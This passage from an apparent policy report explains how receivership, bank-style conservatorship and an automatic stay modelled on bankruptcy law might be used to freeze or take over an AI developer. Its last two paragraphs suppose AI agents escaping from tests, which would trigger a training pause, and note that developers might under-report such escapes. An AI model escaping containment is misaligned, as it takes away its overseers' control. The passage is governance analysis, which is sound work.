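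A receiver is someone a judge appoints to take over a company or its property during a lawsuit, often after a fraud. The company does not have to be insolvent. Both the California law behind the nonprofits' suit and the Florida law behind the state's suit against OpenAI expressly let a judge appoint one. So a San Francisco judge could in principle put a developer under a receiver without new legislation. The plaintiffs would have to show that the company was breaking the law, though, and judges usually try an injunction first. In 2006 a federal judge put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver, after earlier orders had failed and prisoners were dying for lack of treatment. A receiver could make a developer obey a freeze, but the judge would still need separate legal grounds for the freeze.

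Bank regulators have the strongest version of this power. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, can take over a bank in an unsafe condition as conservator before the bank runs out of money. Most of the bank's counterparties then cannot terminate their contracts for 45 days without the FDIC's consent. The bank can sue within 30 days to have the conservator removed, but judges generally cannot interfere with the conservator's work in the meantime.

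Even a regulator's power to take over a company exists mainly to keep the business going. The FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and depositors had access to their money on Monday. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went into a similar conservatorship in 2008 and kept operating. A conservator running an AI developer could halt a model, but the law would have to require the conservator to put safety before the company's value.

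No existing statute lets a regulator take over an AI developer the way it can take over a bank. Banks accept that power as part of a system of charters, inspections and deposit insurance. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the takeover of a savings association before any hearing, partly because banking had long been closely supervised. An AI developer has no such charter and no regular inspector. To create this power, Congress would have to name an agency, define an unsafe condition and find people able to run a frontier laboratory, and the developer's shareholders would probably demand compensation.

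### An automatic freeze for AI

No prominent proposal seems to copy the automatic stay for AI. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day emergency order requires an official's decision. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one is closer to the stay, because it would begin without anyone finding a danger. A law modelled on the stay would have to restrain the developer instead of its creditors. It might pause training whenever one of the developer's agents broke out of a test, and let the developer ask for relief at a hearing within 30 days.

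The trigger would be harder to design than the freeze itself. A bankruptcy filing is easy to verify because the court stamps the petition with a date and time. An AI agent's escape may become known only when the developer reports it, and the developer may not notice it immediately. OpenAI took days to discover the attack on Hugging Face. A developer would also have a reason to look less carefully for escapes if reporting one would stop its training run.
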